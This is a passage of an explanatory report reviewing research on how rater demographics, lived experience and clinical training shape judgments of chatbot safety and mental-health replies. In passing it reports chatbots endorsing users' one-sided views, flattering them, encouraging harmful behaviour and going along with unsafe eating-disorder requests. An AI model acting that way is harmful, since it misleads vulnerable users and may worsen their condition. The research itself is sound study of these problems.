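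*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely individual annotators agreed with the majority when judging whether texts were positive or negative. White annotators had a mean kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference. But the standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27, so a random White annotator would be closer to the majority than a random Black annotator only about 55% of the time. Around a third of all annotators had very low agreement with the majority, far more than a racial gap of this size could explain.

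The 2% in the example comes from a gap that is the same for every text. If Group A scored half of the texts 0.3 higher than Group B and the other half 0.3 lower, the averages would match, but someone who knew both the text and the rater's group could still explain 2% of the variance. Goyal and colleagues found gaps in both directions. A fair test of how well group membership predicts a rating therefore has to give a model both the text and the group.

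### Adding groups to models of individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how one person behaves from how their group behaves on average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing raters' group membership improves predictions of their individual toxicity labels. They used ratings of social media comments that Kumar and colleagues collected in the United States in 2021. Their sample contained 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments by 5,002 people, or about 22 ratings per person.

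They started with a model that had a shared part to process the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's rating habits. They then inserted group-specific layers between the two. For example, all annotators aged 25 to 34 shared a layer that could adjust how the model represented a comment before it reached their individual layers. Because extra layers might help simply by making the model larger, they also built a control version with the same layers but with the annotators shuffled among the groups.

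The table gives macro F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and count the toxic and non-toxic labels equally. A perfect score is 100.

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

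Adding group layers based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference to how well the model predicted individual ratings. Shuffled groups usually did as well as real ones or slightly better.

The model in this result had already learned from past ratings by the same people, and those ratings reflect whatever people have learned from their group. Group membership may still help predict a stranger's ratings. The comments were also a general selection, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected group layers to help more with texts about the groups themselves.

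Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help a model predict ratings by people it has never seen. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings from five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy. Along with each text, the model received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, both, or neither. For new texts rated by annotators seen in training, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

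Demographics helped the model predict ratings by annotators it had seen in training, but not by new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model then learns her individual habits, which may not resemble those of another woman who fits it.

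### The 2026 model

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result. They argue that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator, and that single attributes such as gender are too coarse. Their model turns each annotator's full profile, including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality, into a list of numbers. Training moves two people's profiles closer together when they gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed. The model then combines the profile with the text to predict the person's label.

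On hate speech, this model reached an F1 of 0.725, while a text-only model reached 0.415. But labelling every post as hateful would have scored about 0.60, so the text-only model must have failed for some reason other than its lack of demographics. The gap depends heavily on which language model encodes the text:

| Task and model | Sentence-BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, text only | 0.415 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
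| Hate speech, with profiles | 0.725 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| Toxicity, text only | 0.486 | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| Toxicity, with profiles | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, adding profiles improves performance by about 0.01 on hate speech and 0.03 to 0.04 on toxicity. Even the toxicity gain may not come from demographics, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the profile model on individual raters' labels.

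The larger problem is that Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text rather than by annotator. Of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test set, at most one was missing from the training set. In the toxicity data, about two thirds of the test annotators also appeared in training. Education, age and gender alone allow 144 combinations in the hate-speech data, and ideology, race and sexuality multiply that number, so many of the 2,316 annotators must have had a unique or nearly unique profile. The model could have used these profiles as ID numbers, as Llama did. The comparison had no control that shuffled whole profiles among the annotators, which would have shown whether the content of the profiles mattered.

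The newer model therefore doesn't change the conclusion. It is reasonable evidence that a full profile works better than a separate layer for each annotator when annotators have few ratings. But it would show that demographics predict a new person's ratings only if it accurately predicted ratings from people it wasn't trained on.

### Combinations of attributes

Chatbot safety ratings allow a closer look at combinations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept 104 of these raters after removing careless ones. In the other part, raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater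 who answered "yes" to any of 16 or 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

Group membership can matter a good deal in a single conversation. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe. If the two groups were the same size, group membership would explain about 12% of the variance in these ratings, far more than in the invented example. Still, someone who assumed that every Black rater would call the conversation unsafe would be wrong about three in ten of them.

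Homan and colleagues analysed both parts together with a multilevel model, which accounts for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse than others. Age had a clear effect by itself, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One sentence in the paper's results gives the opposite direction, but its coefficients and discussion both support the direction given here.) The effect of gender by itself was uncertain.

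Race mattered mostly in combination with another trait, such as gender or education. East Asian women reported fewer unsafe conversations than White raters did, while East Asian men did not clearly differ from White men. South Asian women reported more, although the estimate for that combination is also compatible with no extra effect. Many raters lived in India and the model had no term for country, so some of the South Asian difference could be due to country rather than race. The largest estimated difference was for Indigenous raters without a college education, who were about three times as likely as White raters to report a conversation as unsafe. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the plausible range for this figure ran from 0.8 to 15.7.

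These combinations describe the raters in more detail but don't predict their ratings much better. Homan and colleagues say that the models with and without combinations had roughly the same predictive power. They also estimated how widely raters differed for reasons the model didn't include. This spread was 2.33 without demographics, 2.46 with them and 2.25 with combinations as well. It should have dropped sharply if demographics explained most differences between raters. Demographics and the round of data collection together account for 28 to 30% of the variation according to another statistic in the paper. But the rounds used partly different conversations, and such a large share is hard to reconcile with a spread that barely changed.

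In *Whose View of Safety?*, a follow-up on AI-generated images by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. The dataset, DIVE, was designed to have nearly equal numbers of raters in 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Women gave a higher harm score than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with a probability of 0.57. These were the largest gaps for gender and ethnicity, and both are slightly smaller than the 0.58 in the invented example. Age, which had the clearest effect in the chatbot ratings, had almost no effect here. Generation Z raters gave a higher score than Generation X raters with a probability of 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

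Rastogi and colleagues also divided agreement within each group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.30 for Black Millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. These were the only ratios that remained significant after correction for the number of groups tested, and combinations of gender and age showed no significant cohesion. Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24. If a group with a ratio of 1.39 agreed with outsiders at that level, its members would agree with each other at 0.33, which is still low.

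The differences in DIVE were concentrated in images with prejudiced content. Out of 450 such images, simulated five-person panels from each of three groups (South Asian, Latino and Black raters) tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of raters outside the group passed. This would hardly change an average over all 1,000 images, but it might matter a lot to a developer trying to catch prejudiced images.

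Demographic patterns also shift between datasets when language models do the rating. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from three language models with those of human annotators. The models agreed slightly more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, and slightly more with non-White annotators about toxicity in another dataset. The amount of human disagreement about a text was a far better predictor of the models' agreement with an annotator than the annotator's demographics were.

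### Identity as a proxy for experience

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they use demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure. A demographic can predict ratings poorly even when the experience it stands for affects them strongly. Suppose that 40% of women and 10% of men in a rater pool have been harassed online, and that harassment raises a person's rating of a threatening message by one point. The women's mean rating will then be 0.3 points higher than the men's, the same gap as in the first example. If ratings from people with the same history have a standard deviation of 0.9, gender explains about 2% of the variance and harassment about 19%. Ten women recruited from this pool would include four who have been harassed, on average, but recruiters could find ten people with that experience by asking about it directly.

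Díaz and colleagues therefore recommend considering whether people who label online harassment have experienced gender-based harassment. Few studies measure experience directly, and their results are less tidy than the invented numbers. Homan and colleagues, summarising a survey by Kumar and colleagues, report that LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate posts as toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. Those people may have grown used to abuse, or people who are less bothered by abuse may stay longer in places where it is common. "Experience of toxicity" would be a poor screening question, because seeing others attacked may have different effects from being attacked.

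*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. Its 104 participants rated deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers screened participants so that half had relevant lived experience and half did not. Those with lived experience felt that the posts had more to do with them (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = 0.61).

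This null result is weak evidence against screening. With 52 people in each group, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The screening also relied partly on demographics. For posts about gender and sexuality, any woman qualified as having lived experience, while the comparison group was heterosexual men. In the religion scenario, 5 of the 12 people selected for lacking experience said they had it.

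Munir and colleagues also prompted some participants to recall their experience. Before rating, 60 of the 104 read about a public dispute and discussed it with an AI interviewer, which turned their answers into a short first-person story they could reread while rating. Their mean harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066. The effect was at least as large among participants who had not been selected for experience. Many of them drew on things the screening hadn't asked about, such as their class or the region where they grew up.

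A relevant experience may influence a rating only if something brings it to mind. But the interview could also have led people to think the researchers wanted them to find harm. The fall in agreement is some evidence against this, and so are the ratings of posts about gender, which spread out while their mean hardly changed. A developer using such an interview would still need to know whether the story reflected the rater's own view or the interviewer's wording.

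### Asking for a reaction or applying a rule

Even raters with relevant experience may have little chance to use it if the instructions discourage it. Röttger and colleagues, whose terms Munir and colleagues adopt, call instructions prescriptive if raters must apply a given definition and descriptive if raters may give their own view. Under a prescriptive guideline, a Black rater who finds a comment about lynching frightening is supposed to set that reaction aside unless the definition covers it.

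DIVE shows that a small change in the question can shrink group differences. Every rater rated both how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. The probabilities of 0.55 for gender and 0.57 for ethnicity come from the personal question, and they fell to 0.52 and 0.53 for the question about others. This fits the idea that groups give more similar answers when everyone is estimating the same thing, in this case other people's reactions. It doesn't compare applying rules with giving personal reactions, though, because no rater had to apply a policy.

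Experts and the public can disagree even when there is a rule. The in-house experts who write the safety guidelines disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the 350 DICES conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts labelled the conversation unsafe and most raters considered it safe. The experts may have known the policy better, or the policy may have been stricter than the public's idea of safety.

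Developers should therefore decide what they want to learn before they choose raters. To find out whether a reply would hurt people who have been harassed, they should recruit such people and ask how it affects them. To find out whether it breaks a rule, they should train raters to apply the rule, and recruit for experience only where applying it takes particular knowledge, as when Chicago residents could read gang signs.

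### Screening by experience or by demographics

When a task depends on a specific experience, it makes sense to screen raters for it. To learn how a reply about emotional numbness reads to someone who has taken an antidepressant, researchers should ask candidates whether they have taken one and whether it made them numb. Most people do not take antidepressants, so a demographically balanced panel would consist mostly of people who had to guess. The screening questions should be narrow and should not reveal which answer qualifies a candidate for paid work.

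Recruiting raters by demographic group suits questions about the group itself, such as whether a chatbot offends Black users more often than White users. It also suits a developer who thinks disabled people are owed a say in how the chatbot talks about disability. In both cases, selecting only people who have had a particular bad experience would misrepresent the group. Demographics are also a reasonable fallback when the relevant experience is a lifetime of small events that no screening question could capture.

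To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between groups, a study needs about 175 raters per group. Three or five people therefore cannot represent their group unless the differences are much larger, as they are on some texts. Asking all raters about their experience after recruiting them by demographics also helps researchers see whether a gap between women and men is really a gap between people who have been harassed and people who haven't. A developer who needs to predict how particular raters will respond should keep their ID numbers and collect more ratings from each of them.

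## How users, people with lived experience and clinicians rate mental-health responses

In the antidepressant example, Response A comforts the user and agrees that the sister is unfair. Many people would do the same for a friend, and the user might be grateful for it. A therapist could object that the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel. Lay raters often overlook this kind of agreement when clinically trained raters notice it, but researchers have rarely studied whether people who have the condition notice it.

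### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, developed a rubric that sorts nine behaviours in supportive replies into three kinds. The examples below are invented replies to the antidepressant message.

| Kind | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the user, affirming their worth | "It makes sense that her comment hurt." |
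| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing the user's view of who is to blame | "Stopping suddenly can make people irritable, and she may be reacting to that." |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user about causes and motives, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | "She clearly doesn't care what you're going through." |

Raters first decide whether each behaviour occurs in a reply, then score its strength from 1 to 4. For example, a reply endorses the user's view if it says a sister's comment was deliberate, but only reports that view if it says the comment "felt" deliberate. Across 8,930 replies, Endorse scores were almost unrelated to Soothe scores (correlation 0.04), so a reply's warmth barely predicts whether it takes the user's side.

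GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies. Their scores agreed fairly well with the average of two clinically trained raters (kappa between 0.63 and 0.72).

| Change from the default reply, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
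|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist personas were both more comforting than the default, but the friend endorsed more and the therapist reframed more. The friend presented other people's motives or future events as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and agreed about blame 7 points more often. Its language was not reliably more heated, so a reader could not spot the endorsement from the tone.

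### What lay raters noticed

To find out who notices these differences, Chi and colleagues selected 30 posts, each with three replies, which ranged from no endorsement to a lot of it. The two clinically trained raters, from a university counselling programme, each scored 60 of the 90 replies without knowing the personas. The lay raters were 94 American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each read one post and its replies, scored the replies on a simplified rubric, and rated how helpful and desirable they were. Each reply received about three lay ratings.

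Both experts marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters agreed in 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). When both experts marked a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the specificity).

| Kind | Caught when present | Correctly marked absent | Agreement between the experts (kappa) | Agreement between individual lay raters (ICC) |
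|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot for endorsement. But the first two columns suggest that part of the problem is how readily lay raters apply each label. They caught most of the soothing, but they also saw it in 41% of the cases where the experts saw none. For all three kinds of behaviour, lay majorities marked it 45 to 47 percentage points more often when the experts had found it than when they hadn't. So lay raters detected all three about equally well, but were more reluctant to call something endorsement. Clearer instructions might recover some of the missed cases, probably at the cost of more false alarms. The ICC of 0.08 in the last column is more worrying, because it means that a single lay rater's Endorse score carries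 almost no information.

The two experts are also an unreliable standard for endorsement, because they agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Lay raters missed 40% of the cases that both experts marked. Those are the clearest cases, but a third expert might have missed some of them too. Without a third expert's ratings, the study can't show how much of the 40% is due to the lay raters' lack of training.

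Lay raters found the personas about equally helpful, with means of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend and therapist differed by less than half a point, the margin Chi and colleagues had set in advance for treating them as equivalent. Raters did notice some differences, since they guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

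Lay raters could strongly like or dislike endorsement even though they rated the personas equally helpful. Suppose they gave an extra point to every reply that presented someone's motives as fact. If the friend persona did this 13 percentage points more often, as in the full set of replies, its average rating would rise by only 0.13 points, a difference the comparison between personas could miss.

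The lay raters were also judging help that a chatbot offered to strangers. A user who has just quarrelled with their sister may care much more about having someone on their side than a rater paid to read about the quarrel would. The user may also know that the sister has been cruel for years, which would make the endorsement correct. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly. They looked only at first replies and did not measure what happened to users afterwards, so the 12 missed endorsements may not all have been harmful.

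### Users and therapists rating the same kind of answer

Training seemed to make little difference when the form had different questions. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 people from Prolific, whom they call users, and 23 licensed therapists to rate both answers to three questions, without mentioning that a language model had written some of the answers.

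Users and therapists both rated the language models' answers higher than those written by therapists for clarity, answering the question, support, respect and overall liking. The therapists also found the models' answers more acceptable from a professional perspective. Yet about three quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot for general mental-health information, and 4% would recommend one for the sort of advice given in therapy.

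This agreement between the groups is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues had checked that none of the answers was harmful, so the therapists had little harm to catch. Apart from the question about professional acceptability, the form mostly covered tone and clarity, which people can judge without clinical training. The therapists' forum answers were also much shorter than the models' answers and may have been written quickly. Even though both groups liked the models' answers, they might still disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better, which is the choice that preference data usually records.

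About 106 of the 150 users had been in therapy. Wang and colleagues tested whether this changed the gap between how users rated the model's answer and how they rated the therapist's. In the table, a negative number means the gap was less favourable to the model among users who had been in therapy than among those who had not. Wang and colleagues report the ChatGPT column directly, and adding their interaction terms gives the other two figures.

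| Time in therapy | ChatGPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −1.52 | +0.23 | – |
| 1–5 years | −0.83 | – | – |
| 5–10 years | −1.09 | – | – |
| Over 10 years | −1.11 | – | +1.45 |

For ChatGPT, the odds of giving the model a larger lead were about a fifth as high among people with less than a year of therapy as among people who had never had any (coefficient −1.52). People with more therapy also favoured ChatGPT less, but their results were not statistically significant. For Gemini, the effect of less than a year of therapy disappeared. For Llama, people with more than ten years of therapy favoured the model more than people who had never had any, but only about nine users had been in therapy that long, and each rated one Llama answer.

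It is also unclear whether the gap narrows because people who have been in therapy like ChatGPT's answers less or because they like the therapists' answers more. Having been in therapy is only a rough sign of relevant experience, because the questions covered more than 30 topics.

### Raters who have the condition

No published study seems to have collected ratings from both clinicians and people with a mental-health condition on the same chatbot replies about that condition. The closest studies have small samples, include only one of the groups, or use different questions for each group.

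The best-known comparison of this kind involved autistic workers, although autism is not a mental illness. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) invited 11 of them to discuss their own problems at work with GPT-4 and with a graduate student secretly posing as a chatbot. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. They rated it 5.75 out of 7 for helpfulness, against 4.20 for the student. The preference held for the last five participants, for whom the researchers matched the length and speed of the replies.

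Afterwards, a counsellor and job coach who specialises in training neurodivergent people read the transcripts. She would have given much of the same advice, such as keeping a written record of a conflict with a supervisor, but she thought some of it could backfire. GPT-4's advice included being "approachable", which an autistic person may not know how to do, and embracing one's unique qualities, which had already got many of her clients into trouble. The advice also tended to rely on difficult meetings going well, so it left people unprepared for a supervisor who refused a request.

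The workers compared GPT-4 with a student who had three years of work experience, while the coach, who gave no scores, compared it with what she would have told a client. Five of the workers said they had nobody to turn to for help with communication at work. The workers mostly praised how GPT-4 presented its advice, citing clear lists, quick replies, privacy and a lack of judgment. GPT-4 might well have explained things in a way that suited them while still giving some of them bad advice.

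The coach's main objection was that the advice suited people who aren't autistic. One might expect autistic raters to spot this problem, and four of the 11 did worry about the assumptions GPT-4 made. But the others might not have recognised bad advice about social rules, since those rules were what they were asking about. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), an analysis of social media posts, also describes autistic users relying on ChatGPT to translate between their own way of communicating and other people's.

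### Suicidal thoughts and crisis referrals

The largest study of people with relevant experience has no clinician ratings. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The participants ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three kept the conversation going or adapted to the user, and three offered crisis resources or a handover to a human.

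The researchers combined each person's rankings into a score from −3 (always preferring to keep talking) to +3 (always preferring resources or a handover). The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had such thoughts, and +0.07 among people with at least two signs of high risk. Clinical guidelines would most strongly recommend a handover for this last group. Still, at least 70% of the at-risk participants approved of a chatbot directing people to human support, and across the whole sample the most popular response acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources.

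Participants' reasons for using a chatbot help explain the reluctance. One in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would look after him if they had to go into hospital. Clinicians who can assess suicide risk won't necessarily know about such circumstances, and neither will lay raters. But the ranking concerned an imagined message, and people may want something different in an actual crisis.

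*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with scripted users who mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but the number of refusals before they stopped varied widely, and newer versions stopped sooner. Clinicians and users may disagree about whether that is an improvement. A clinician may see a missed chance to save someone, while a user who has refused three times may close the window if the chatbot asks again.

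Safety tests for mental-health conversations rely heavily on clinicians. Twelve clinicians helped design *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a 30-item form to rate how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. They also judged how realistic the simulated users were, which people who have been suicidal could presumably judge too.

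### Peer supporters and other conditions

Peer supporters and mental-health professionals may not agree on how realistic a simulated client is. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, asked 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore to chat with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Peer supporters give non-clinical help that often draws on their own experience of mental illness, although the study doesn't report whether these 12 had any. Six mental-health professionals then watched recordings of the chats. Both groups rated the client's realism from 1 to 7, and the supporters' ratings averaged 4.8 and the professionals' 3.8. The ratings were only weakly correlated (0.18), but with 12 chats the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive.

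The professionals also thought the supporters often gave advice before they understood the problem, although the supporters said they had avoided giving it. When the client told one supporter about wanting to "escape from all these", the professionals saw a possible sign of risk that called for more questions. They found many of the supporters' messages too long or complicated for someone in distress. The two groups may have seen the chats differently because the supporters had to reply while the professionals could just watch. No real client took part, so none could judge whether the advice came too early.

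For eating disorders, the evidence from clinicians and patients comes from separate studies. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, consulted clinical specialists and found that certain wording in a user's message makes a language model more likely to go along with an unsafe request. *Collective Voice* (2025), which describes a chatbot built around the experience of people who have recovered, cites a study in which people with eating disorders felt empowered by talking to a chatbot and considered it a private place to open up, which could be true even of a chatbot that goes along with unsafe requests. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people with conditions such as depression, OCD and PTSD about how chatbots compare with counsellors, but the interviews don't show how they would have scored particular replies. There seem to be no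 comparable ratings from people with psychosis or an addiction.

### Two explanations for a gap

If users like a reply that clinicians reject, the users may be missing a harm that clinicians are trained to notice. This is most plausible when a condition affects what people want. Someone with an eating disorder who asks for a stricter diet may be delighted to get one. A reply that takes the user's side could have a similar effect, because it feels good to hear that your sister is in the wrong, and the harm only appears later if the quarrel drags on. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives this some support. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported the same benefits from chatbots as other participants did, but more often reported that a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to people or reinforced an unfounded belief. A developer who measured only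 how helpful people found the chatbot would have seen no difference between the two groups.

In the same survey, participants rejected flattery more firmly than any other chatbot behaviour and rated honesty about uncertainty as more important than warmth (4.46 against 3.99 out of 5). However, people can only object to flattery that they recognise, and users who believe it will probably remember it as good advice.

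Clinicians may undervalue users' need to be heard without burdening someone else. Not wanting to burden or worry another person was the most common reason participants gave for turning to a chatbot (62%), even though most of them were already in therapy or on medication. To them, a reply that quickly passes them on to a human may seem like a refusal to listen. Referrals may also achieve less than clinicians hope. People whose chatbots suggested professional help more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09), although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile effect. Suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with about twice the odds of users contacting someone they trusted. These are only correlations, and chatbots may suggest friends mainly to people who have mentioned having friends.

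Some disagreements arise from different goals. Jang and colleagues point out that job coaches usually help people fit in with what employers expect, while some autistic people regard that as pressure to hide who they are. A coach may understand what users want and still give more weight to keeping the job.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Ratings only measure what people think of a reply, so researchers would need to know how users fare afterwards to tell which explanation is right. Chi and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time, and Wang and colleagues warn that poorly rated answers may still be more therapeutic.

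In a useful trial, clinicians and people with the condition would first rate the same replies, so that researchers could see where the two groups disagree. The researchers would then randomly assign new users with the condition to one of two chatbots that differ in the disputed behaviour and as little else as possible. If the groups disagreed about endorsement, one chatbot could take the user's side and the other could offer alternative explanations, with equal warmth. Over the next few months, the researchers would track users' distress, relationships and reliance on the chatbot, and whether they sought help from other people.

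If users are missing a harm, users of the endorsing chatbot should be at least as satisfied at first but do worse later, for example by staying distressed for longer or falling out with more people. If clinicians are undervaluing something, those users should do as well or better, perhaps because they felt understood and confided more. The analysis would have to include everyone who stopped using their chatbot, because a chatbot that drove away its most distressed users would otherwise look better than it was.

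Any effect of a chatbot's style on distress is likely to be small. A trial would need about 390 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and more to allow for dropouts. Suicide attempts are so rare that measuring an effect on them would require a far larger trial, and assigning suicidal people to a reply that clinicians consider dangerous would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead compare the same users before and after an update that makes a chatbot stop suggesting referrals sooner, although updates usually change other things too.

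The choice of outcomes can favour one side of the trial. An autistic worker who follows the coach's advice may keep a job but come home exhausted from hiding their autism, while one who follows GPT-4's may lose the job and feel relieved. The coach's advice would look better if the trial measured only employment, but worse if it measured only exhaustion. Users and clinicians would therefore have to agree on what to measure, or the trial would at least have to include the outcomes each group cares about.

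## Why clinicians disagree with one another about mental-health responses

Researchers usually judge lay raters against clinicians. Chi and colleagues did this and found that lay raters missed endorsement, but the two clinically trained raters in that study agreed only weakly with each other about endorsement. Developers also use clinicians' ratings to train and test chatbots, and they often hire only two or three clinicians, so how good a chatbot looks may depend on which ones they hire.

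### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of this problem in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. For example, one user only hints at a drinking problem, while another says outright that they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, for 360 responses in total.

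Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They first spent 90 minutes going over the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. The table gives the ICC for a single rater's score.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
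| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

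An ICC below 0.40 is usually considered poor, and every factor fell well below that threshold. On boundaries, only about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improves reliability, but the ICCs for those averages still range only from 0.22 to 0.56.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous topics. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, although only a fifth of all responses did. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.60 points away from the mean for that response when the topic was suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. (The paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more for hallucinations.) The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, though small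 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

### Three outlooks and the case against averaging

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and tolerated a limited response if it was safe. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another and a chatbot can't identify who is reading.

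Psychiatrists A and C disagree most clearly about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Response B to the antidepressant message tells the user to call their prescriber. If it says nothing about being an AI, it would probably get a 4 from A and a 2 from C. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly over-directive response, a description neither psychiatrist would give.

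Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging the psychiatrists' ratings. "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all," Jafari says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). They think the psychiatrists hold different but defensible ideas of good care, so further discussion would only pressure someone into giving up a reasonable position. Adding raters would only measure the same compromise more precisely. Averaging is also a policy choice, since it determines which mistakes a chatbot makes and which users suffer from them.

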